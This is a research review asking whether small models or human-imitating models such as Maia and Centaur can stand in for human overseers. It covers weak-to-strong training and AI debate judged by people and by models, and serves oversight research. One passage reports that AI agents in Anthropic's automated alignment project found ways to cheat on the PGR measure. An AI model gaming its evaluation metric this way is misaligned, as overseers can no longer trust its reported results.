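A program that matches half of people's moves may match fewer than half of their mistakes, because people often play good moves, some of them obvious, such as taking back a piece. Strong engines match people mainly where people find a good move. All the programs, including Maia, were worse at predicting bad moves than good ones. Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did, but its overall accuracy still overstates how well it would reproduce human errors.

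A model that always plays the move it considers most likely can also make fewer mistakes than the players it imitates. Suppose 40% of players at some level find the right move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly between four different mistakes. The model plays the right move because it is the most likely one, although most players go wrong. To make mistakes as often as people do, a stand-in would have to choose moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It would then match individual moves less often and score lower in the table, even though its errors would be more like those of a group of people.

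McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate networks to predict whether a person was about to make a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation. For positions that many people had faced, a larger network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of them had blundered.

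Human blunders are therefore partly predictable from the position, without knowing who is playing. The specialised networks predicted them far better than the Maia models did. To find where overseers will fail, an experimenter may do better with a model that predicts failure than with one that imitates the overseer.

### Later models of human play

The original Maia models were trained separately, and the model for one rating level might find the right move, the next might blunder, and the one after that might find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single model that takes both players' ratings as an input. On the original test games, it matched 53.3% of human moves on average, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original models. It was also much more consistent. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions,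 compared with 1% for the original models.

Prompts could not reliably make language models answer exams at a chosen skill level. The chess model Maia-2 learned from millions of games how players at each rating tend to move, and changing a player's rating changed its predicted move in up to 22% of positions.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast games:

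| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia, nearest of the nine models | 92 million in total | 51.6% |

The large Maia-3 has about 16 times as many parameters as the small one but matched only 1.7 percentage points more human moves. A network's design and inputs made more difference than its size, since the smallest Maia-3 nearly equalled Allie, which is 70 times larger. GPT-3.5, a general language model, also matched more human moves than Maia-2, but unlike Maia-2 it received the game's earlier moves as input.

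The earlier moves in a game seem to affect what people play next more than Tang and colleagues believed when they left them out. Monroe and colleagues found that recent history improved predictions substantially, and *Otter* (2026), which describes another model of human play, reports a gain of 5.24 percentage points from the last 20 moves. *Otter* also found that time pressure affects people's moves at every level of skill. People's mistakes therefore depend on the plan they were following and the time they had left, as well as on the position. A stand-in for someone reviewing an AI's work might similarly need information about what the reviewer had already read and how rushed they were.

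None of these scores comes with a measure of how often human players choose the same move as each other. Tang and colleagues note that this rate must be far below 100%, because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. It is unclear how much of the remaining 43% is predictable.

### An imitated mistake doesn't imply missing knowledge

A model that blunders like a beginner may still encode information about the position that a beginner lacks. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to predict 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece was under threat, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the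 model's rating setting.

The researchers then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move, separately for each of 71 chess concepts. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on the model's activity at the highest rating. The model's activity at low ratings therefore still contained most of the information needed to choose the better move.

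These positions were chosen because the model could solve them at a higher setting, so the figures don't apply to chess in general. The 172 facts also concern only the current board. Tang and colleagues had found that an engine's overall evaluation of the position, which is a broader judgement, was easier to read from Maia-2's activity at higher ratings. At the low-rated setting, the model may therefore keep the facts about the board but lose some of this judgement.

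This could matter in experiments that give the overseer help. If an AI assistant points out a threat, a model that already registers the threat may correct itself more easily than a person who doesn't understand it. People also overlook things they understand, so the model isn't necessarily unlike them. But a model and a person who make the same mistake may still respond differently to a hint.

### Centaur: the same method for psychology experiments

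Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied the second method to 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The tasks included choosing between slot machines, memorising letters and gambling on lotteries. The researchers wrote each session out as text and created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

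Each model's score is its average surprisal at people's actual choices, using natural logarithms. Raising e to the power of minus this average gives a typical probability of those choices, which is easier to interpret. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
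| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

With new participants, Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its results on unfamiliar tasks, which are more relevant to oversight, are mixed. One test replaced a cover story about spaceships with one about magic carpets but kept the same task. Another used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test, and no experiment in the training data had tested logic. LSAT questions normally have five options, and if participants saw all five, giving each the same probability would score 20%, slightly better than Centaur. A few confident wrong predictions can lower this kind of average a lot,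 so Centaur may still have learned something about how people answer. But this is the task closest to judging an argument, and the main evidence that Centaur can predict people's answers on it is that it beat Llama.

Centaur is also given each participant's real choices up to that point, which an experimenter using it in place of a person would not have. Binz and colleagues therefore ran it on its own earlier choices in three kinds of experiment. In one slot-machine task, it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did. In another task, its simulated participants varied in strategy much as real ones do.

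*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a smaller model, Minitaur, which was made in the same way from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and did less well. Minitaur predicted people well on tasks close to its training data but less reliably on unfamiliar ones. A good imitation of human limitations may therefore need a larger model.

### Criticism of Centaur

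Some critics doubt that Centaur does the tasks at all. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), from researchers at Zhejiang University, followed up a similar result by Xie and Zhu in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best, and it still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. On two of the four, it did so even when it was given only the sequence of keys that a participant had pressed. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can exploit such habits without information about what the choices mean.

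In another condition, the team replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A person who followed the order would press J, but Centaur still predicted the choices of the original participants, who had never seen that order. Centaur did predict people better with the real instructions, so the instructions do have some effect. But its failure to adjust to the new order is a serious weakness for oversight research, where experimenters often want to know what happens when they change the instructions, for example by telling a judge to be more sceptical.

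Others object that Centaur lacks human limits. According to a news article in Science (2025), critics pointed out that it can recall far more digits and react much faster than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in ways no person would. A stand-in with near-perfect recall would not reproduce the mistakes an overseer makes after forgetting the start of a long argument.

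A more philosophical objection is that prediction isn't explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities. Binz and colleagues partly anticipated both points. They described turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as the next step. They also showed that Centaur, like people, predicted human players much more accurately than artificial ones in simple economic games (64% against 35%). So Centaur, once trained on people, doesn't fit everything equally well, but the same method might still fit other data if trained on it. A stand-in only needs to give the same answers as people, so the objection matters mainly on tasks where nobody has checked whether it does.

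### What such a model could do in an oversight experiment

The chess results strongly support training a stand-in on human decisions instead of weakening a capable model. Such a stand-in could make roughly the kinds of mistakes people make at a chosen skill level, and experimenters could run it as many times as they liked.

Centaur could also help researchers find human errors to describe and study directly. Binz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the explanation that people pick the product more experts like and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A rule that combined the two considerations then predicted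 people's choices as well as Centaur did. An overseer who hears conflicting advice from several AIs faces a similar choice, and an experimenter could build a rule like this into a stand-in without modeling the whole person.

The main difficulty is finding training data, because few records exist of people trying to judge work that is too hard for them to check. Maia can predict moves in positions it has never seen, but these come from the same kinds of games it learned from. A model trained on people's mistakes with easier work might repeat those mistakes on harder work where people would make different ones. Researchers could measure this by training a stand-in on human judgements of easy questions and comparing its answers on hard ones with those of new participants. But they would have to collect much of the human data that the stand-in was meant to replace.

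The AI under supervision can make this worse. Maia learned from games between people, so its training positions were ones that human opponents create. In an oversight experiment, a strong model may choose its arguments according to what the overseer accepts. If it trains against a stand-in, it may find arguments that fool the stand-in but would not fool a person, and these are likely to be unlike anything in the stand-in's human training data.

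## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's mistakes

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, including the wrong ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Many later experiments use it, so it matters whether a small model's errors affect a stronger model as people's errors would.

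### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The researchers first fine-tune a small model on correct answers to half of a dataset. This weak supervisor then labels the other half, and because it isn't very capable, some of its labels are wrong. Next, they fine-tune a much more capable model, the strong student, on these labels alone. To measure how much the wrong labels lower the student's accuracy, they also fine-tune a fresh copy of the strong model on correct answers and use its accuracy as the ceiling.

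The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if every label had been correct.

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012, which labelled 40,000 photographs. The students were DINO networks, which had learned from pictures without labels. The researchers left these networks unchanged, trained a simple classifier on their internal activity, and tested it on 10,000 other photographs.

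| Student network | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 student beat AlexNet by 7.6 percentage points out of a possible 18.3, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%. The ResNet-50 student was less accurate but had a higher PGR because its ceiling was much lower.

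AlexNet's κ with people was low on cue-conflict images, but here it labelled ordinary photographs, on which its errors may have been more like people's. Burns and colleagues did not compare any of their supervisors' errors with people's.

A high PGR doesn't always mean that the student learned much from its supervisor. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life. The supervisor got 52.6% right and the ceiling was 87.0%, but the student already got 79.4% right before any training, which would give it a PGR of 78% by the formula above. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a different score that starts from the untrained student's accuracy, and by that score ordinary training on the supervisor's labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement.

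### Language, chess and human preferences

For their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The researchers tried three kinds of task:

| Task | PGR with plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 20% even for very large gaps between the models, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
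| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | First training on the conversations without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case. The usual explanation is that a model trained on much of the internet has already learned a lot about grammar or science, so the supervisor's labels only need to indicate which part of this knowledge to use.

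EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, attributes the effect to the student's initial bias, which is much stronger towards the truth than towards copying the supervisor. The labels are better evidence of how the supervisor labels than of the truth, because the supervisor produced them, but limited training on them doesn't overcome that bias. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve.

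The results for chess and preferences were less encouraging. In chess, PGR fell as the student grew, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Preference prediction, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, had the lowest PGR. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers found better methods.

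### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

The confidence loss is a change to the training objective that rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. On a task with two possible answers, it has the same effect as replacing the supervisor's label with a mixture:

training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

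Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Plain training would push the student towards 30%. If the student's prediction rounds to 1 and α is 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so the student still predicts that the statement is true, with slightly more confidence.

The method helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, because it reinforces the student's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers. It also worked slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. EleutherAI found that it beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.135). The original study had also found little effect at the model sizes EleutherAI used.

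### How much the students copied

A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers perfectly would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. Weak-to-strong training therefore works only if the student does not fully fit its training labels.

Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students learned some of the errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 points on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

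In the experiments, the students also agreed with their supervisors at a rate that was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. In those cases, the students must have copied some of the supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, for example, a student that copied none of its errors could agree with it on at most 70%.

Goel and colleagues estimated more directly how often strong models repeat a weak supervisor's mistakes. They looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the strong model could answer after training on correct answers. Strong models trained on the supervisor's labels instead got 71.9% of these questions right. Each question had two possible answers, so they repeated the supervisor's mistake on about 28% of them.

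Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because larger models have more capacity to learn those errors and the training rewarded them for doing so. The researchers suggest that large pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. But on the language tasks, a student that doesn't copy an error gives the right answer. The larger students may have copied fewer errors because they knew more of the answers, so the result doesn't establish that the errors were hard to learn.

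### Equal accuracy, different errors

To test whether the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues changed some correct answers to wrong ones, making several sets of labels exactly as accurate as the small model's. In one set, they picked the answers to change at random. In others, they changed the answers to the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the ceiling model was least sure, or those on which it was most confidently right.

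PGR varied widely between these sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random. They began to copy errors much sooner when those errors fell on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, than when the errors came from the small model. Two supervisors with equal accuracy can therefore produce very different students, which is the strongest experimental reason not to choose a stand-in by accuracy alone.

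A simpler experiment separated errors that a student can reproduce from errors that it can't. The researchers recorded the internal activity of a medium-sized model as it read science questions. The supervisor was a classifier that could use only part of this activity. The student could use all of it, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

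They then combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the supervisor's systematic ones.

If people's labels work in the same way, one person's occasional slips would do little harm in a large dataset, but the strong model would still learn the mistakes that most people share. For example, nearly everyone draws the same false conclusion from a few syllogisms. For this kind of experiment, whether a small model shares people's common mistakes may therefore matter more than whether it matches any one person.

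Making labels harder to imitate isn't enough to improve the student. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the small model's labels, the students imitated the labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not become more accurate.

### When copying takes no effort

The researchers also tested an extreme case. They ended every prompt with the supervisor's opinion, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels simply by repeating what it had just read. The average PGR almost disappeared:

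| | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Supervisor's label in the prompt | 0.002 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it no longer came close to solving the problem. So it had succeeded with the original prompts partly because the supervisor's answers were hard to predict.

This is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because a future model would have to work out what its human supervisors would answer and would sometimes guess wrong. But this is still strong evidence that the results depend on how easily the student can predict its supervisor.

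### Whether people's errors would be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues raise this as a serious problem for their own method. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. Training on human labels might then teach such a model to answer as a person would, even when the person is wrong. The student models in the experiments had no comparable training in imitating a small model. If small-model errors are harder to copy than human errors, the results overstate how well human supervision would work.

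The chess and psychology models discussed earlier could partly predict what people would do, which makes the first part of this argument plausible. But the argument requires that a strong model can predict people's errors better than a small model's errors on the same questions, and nobody seems to have measured this.

Human supervision could also work better than the experiments suggest if people resemble the strong model less than small models do. It is unknown which effect would be stronger.

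Burns and colleagues describe another difference, which makes the results look too hopeful whoever the supervisor is. The students had probably seen material like the language tasks in training, along with people's correct answers. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out, because no person will have written it down. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, since the DINO networks had never seen labels of any kind and their students still recovered about half of the gap.

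People also tend to be reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones, and a small model may find different questions hard. Burns and colleagues came closest to testing this human pattern with chess puzzles, whose ratings measure how hard they are for people. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. The training improved the models overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as they did without it, or slightly worse. So even perfect supervision on easy problems may not help a model with hard ones.

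No human difficulty ratings were available for the language tasks, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge which of two questions was easier. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with human ratings on mathematics problems, but on some language tasks they agreed poorly with another measure of difficulty, the confidence of weak models. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for small models. An experimenter who used a model to predict which questions human overseers would get wrong could easily choose the wrong questions.

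### Which errors a student inherits

Later mathematical work explains why two equally accurate supervisors can have such different effects. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by a linear method, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed network. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it isn't. In the simplest case, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth:

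student's error = A + the part it can represent

student's gain over its supervisor = the part it can't represent − A

Here A is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. In an invented example, A is 1 and two supervisors each have an error of 5. The student can represent 1 unit of the first supervisor's error and 4 units of the second's. If it trains on the first supervisor's labels, its error is 2 (1 + 1), which is 3 less than the supervisor's. If it trains on the second's, its error is 5 (1 + 4), so it doesn't improve on its supervisor.

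The split depends on the student as well as the supervisor. A small model might therefore be a fair substitute for people when one student learns from it but not when another does. Experimenters would have to repeat the comparison whenever they moved to a stronger student.

In simulations by Li and Cai, the more accurate supervisors were often not the most useful. The rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai tested only artificial data, and their exact results don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

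They also prove that an experimenter can't always discover the problem without correct answers. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical labels and the trained students behave identically, but the truth differs. Training on the supervisor's labels helps in one situation and does harm in the other. An experimenter can't tell the two apart with any amount of unlabelled data, but can with a limited number of correct answers. EleutherAI reached a similar practical conclusion, that somebody would need something more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check whether a superhuman model had learned the right thing.

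A supervisor's blind spots are harder for a student model to overcome than its random errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear models, concludes that a student can filter out much of the noise in its supervisor's labels. But if the supervisor lacks a concept, the student's performance has a ceiling, because matching the labels forces it to discard information it could have used. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves under different assumptions that training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The error remains even when the strong model first rewrites the labels. In a test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weak supervisors.

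In other analyses, students do much better under certain conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simplified networks in which the student's error can shrink with the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error would cut the student's by three quarters. With other tasks or training times, the student improves less or not at all.

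*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), an analysis of small image networks, shows that the length of training also matters. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early on, but Oh, Song and Yun observed that training for too long can undo this. Burns and colleagues saw a similar early gain and later decline in language models.

Whether the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor can depend on the training examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard ones that only the strong model can use. Suppose some product reviews contain both an obvious word such as "terrible" and subtle sarcasm. The supervisor labels them correctly because of the word, and the student can learn from those labels to recognize the sarcasm. It can then correctly label sarcastic reviews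 that contain no obvious word, which the supervisor would get wrong. In the paper's experiments, weak-to-strong training worked where examples containing both kinds of pattern were common.

This is another way a small model can be a misleading substitute for a human supervisor. If people and small models rely on different easy patterns, they will label different examples correctly, and the student will have different correct examples from which to learn the hard pattern.

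### Methods that work for one kind of supervisor

Researchers have developed many ways to raise PGR, and most have tested them with small models as supervisors. Some of these methods could not work with human supervisors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a network to predict from a supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was correct, then kept only the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct. On the science and everyday-knowledge questions, students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on correct answers in five of eight comparisons, and better in one. Nobody can read a person's internal activity in this way, so these results apply only to AI supervisors.

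Methods that need only the supervisor's answers could in principle be used with people, but people may answer differently from weak models. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks the supervisor several times and gives less weight to unreliable labels. According to the paper, human labels would require further work because annotators differ in bias and expertise. The method would also miss any mistake that a person makes every time, as happens with some reasoning errors.

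A training method that relies on the strong model's own knowledge should depend less on who the supervisor is. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) found that some labels from the weak supervisor harm the strong model (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). They trained a classifier to recognise questions the strong model can already answer, and used its own answers for those. This avoids some of the supervisor's errors, whether the supervisor is a person or a model, but the supervisor still has to label the questions the strong model can't answer.

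A method can also be tuned too closely to one small supervisor. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days trying to raise PGR with a half-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, and reached 0.23. A team of AI agents running Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

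In a technical account of the project, Anthropic reports that the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure, and warns that researchers need measures that agents can't overfit. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. A PGR near 1 with one small model is therefore weak evidence that a method would work with other models, and even weaker evidence that it would work with people.

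### Using people as the weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues defend the use of small models mainly on practical grounds. Experiments without human participants are fast, and researchers can run them with any two models and on any task with known answers. In most earlier studies, people supervised AI systems less capable than themselves. Making the supervisor weaker than the model removed one major difference from the future problem. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the design was still an imperfect substitute and listed the remaining differences.

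They also proposed checking this by having third graders (about eight or nine years old) label the data for a strong model. If the results resembled those with small models, the differences between children and models would probably not matter much for this purpose. Three years later, nobody appears to have published such an experiment with children or any other people as the weak supervisors.

*REALM* (2026) addresses the problem that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model absorb the errors of unreliable annotators. Its method estimates each annotator's expertise during training and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On three real datasets whose annotators varied in skill, it beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. This suggests that a model can avoid some errors that only certain annotators make, but the study didn't test errors that nearly all annotators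 share.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), models trained without outside labels did as well as or better than models trained on human supervision. Human labels may therefore add little on tasks a model already understands. But neither study compares human labels with equally accurate labels from a small model, so neither shows whether a small model's labels are a fair substitute for human ones.

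In a direct test, researchers would train the same strong model on three equally accurate sets of labels for the same questions: one from people, one from a small model, and one made by adding random errors to the correct answers. If the strong model did clearly worse with people's labels than with the small model's, the results of earlier experiments would have been too optimistic. They could also train the strong model to predict each supervisor's answers to new questions, to see whether people's errors are easier to learn.

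Some of the data needed for this test already exist. In the exam study by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the students' average. Picking one student's answer at random for each question would give a realistic set of human labels. Using the most popular answer instead would remove many individual students' mistakes before training. The dataset has only 3,202 questions, compared with the 50,000 chess puzzles that Burns and colleagues used, so the test might miss a modest difference.

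Students and children would still be imperfect substitutes for expert overseers. They often get a question wrong because they haven't learned the subject. An expert reviewing an AI's work may know the subject well and still miss an error because the conclusion sounds right or the argument is too long to keep in mind.

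## People and models judging the same debates

Several teams have had both people and models judge AI debates. These experiments come closest to directly testing whether a model can stand in for a human overseer.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge reads their arguments and decides which answer is right. This works only if judges tend to find the truthful side more convincing. The three researchers hoped judges would, because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie.

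Researchers usually compare debate with two simpler set-ups. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, and the experimenters usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. In the unaided baseline, the judge sees only the question and the possible answers. In real use, only the judge would be human, so a small model that replaces a person acts as the judge, as in artificial sandwiching.

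### One reading task, judged by people and by models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested human and model judges on questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Only the debaters could read the story. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debates lasted three rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story, so judges could see which ones were genuine.

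The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. To make them persuasive, the team had them write 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model chose the most convincing one. In the main experiment, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People and models were both most accurate with debate, less accurate with a consultant, and least accurate unaided. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over unaided judging for both groups. A consultant raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for models, so debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for models. A study with only model judges would have got the order right but reported a lead more than twice as large as the one for people.

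The gains from switching from consultancy to debate look more alike for people and models when expressed as a share of errors. The switch cut people's errors by 45% (from 22% of answers to 12%) and the models' by 48% (from 46% to 24%). Compared with unaided judging, debate lowered both error rates by 28 points, which was 70% of people's errors but only 54% of the models'.

These margins are uncertain. With 47 questions, a model's score of 76% has a standard error of about 6 points, and the unaided human score came from a separate experiment with 24 questions. The ranking of debate above consultancy is more secure, because debate again beat consultancy for every judge when the team tested only models on 400 questions.

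The order did differ in one respect. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds left people's accuracy unchanged but lowered the models'.

The strongest model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so it was weaker than the debaters only because it couldn't read the story. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, became clearly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. The team had also tried a weaker judge with no text hidden from it. Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4 on exam questions, but debate didn't help. The paper's main results therefore provide little evidence about small models as judges.

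### Whether people and models misjudge the same debates

Khan and colleagues collected much of the data needed to compare people's and models' errors debate by debate, but did not make that comparison. For GPT-4-Turbo, which judged the same transcripts as the people, they report only how well its confidence matched its accuracy. It was overconfident, while people judging debates were underconfident. Measuring how often people agree with each other, as a ceiling for agreement between models and people, would require new data because the team generated a new transcript for each person, even when two people had the same question.

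There is indirect evidence that different arguments persuade people and models. The team rated debaters by how often they convinced model judges, on a scale like the one used in chess. GPT-4-Turbo scored 141, a version of Claude 2.1 scored 79, and a version of GPT-3.5 scored −60. When people judged debates in which each of the two weaker debaters argued against a copy of itself, their accuracy was very similar for both, despite the large gap in ratings. A debater trained to convince a model judge may therefore learn tactics that work less well on people.

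Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared individual judgements. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides and cited sources. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

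The researchers also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy after debate was:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with personas unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with personas known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The plain models matched people's accuracy almost exactly, including one with only 7 billion parameters. The personas were meant to make the model more like the participants, but they moved its accuracy away from theirs.

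The researchers then had models judge the same claims using the same arguments that people had seen. After debates, the model without a persona gave the same answer as the person 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree on 58% of claims by chance, rather than the 50% the paper uses for comparison. Because each claim was either true or false, the formula for error consistency can be applied directly, and it gives a κ of about 0.24. With personas, agreement was 66.1%, and κ falls to about 0.13 because these models were more accurate, and more accurate judges agree more often by chance. These estimates assume that the models were as accurate on these claims as in the table.

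In debates, the personas therefore made GPT-4o a better judge but probably a worse substitute for a person. They helped more in consultancy, where they raised its agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%. Rahman and colleagues do not report how often two people agreed on the same debate, so the κ of 0.24 cannot be compared with agreement between people.

### Experiments with only model judges

Most of the evidence across different subjects comes from model judges alone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to Gemini Pro 1.5. The study used 128 questions per task and about five million model calls, a scale that would be far too expensive with people.

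Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat letting the judge answer directly only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, it had a small advantage or none. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a related criticism, that most of the field's positive findings come from experiments that withhold reference material from the judge.

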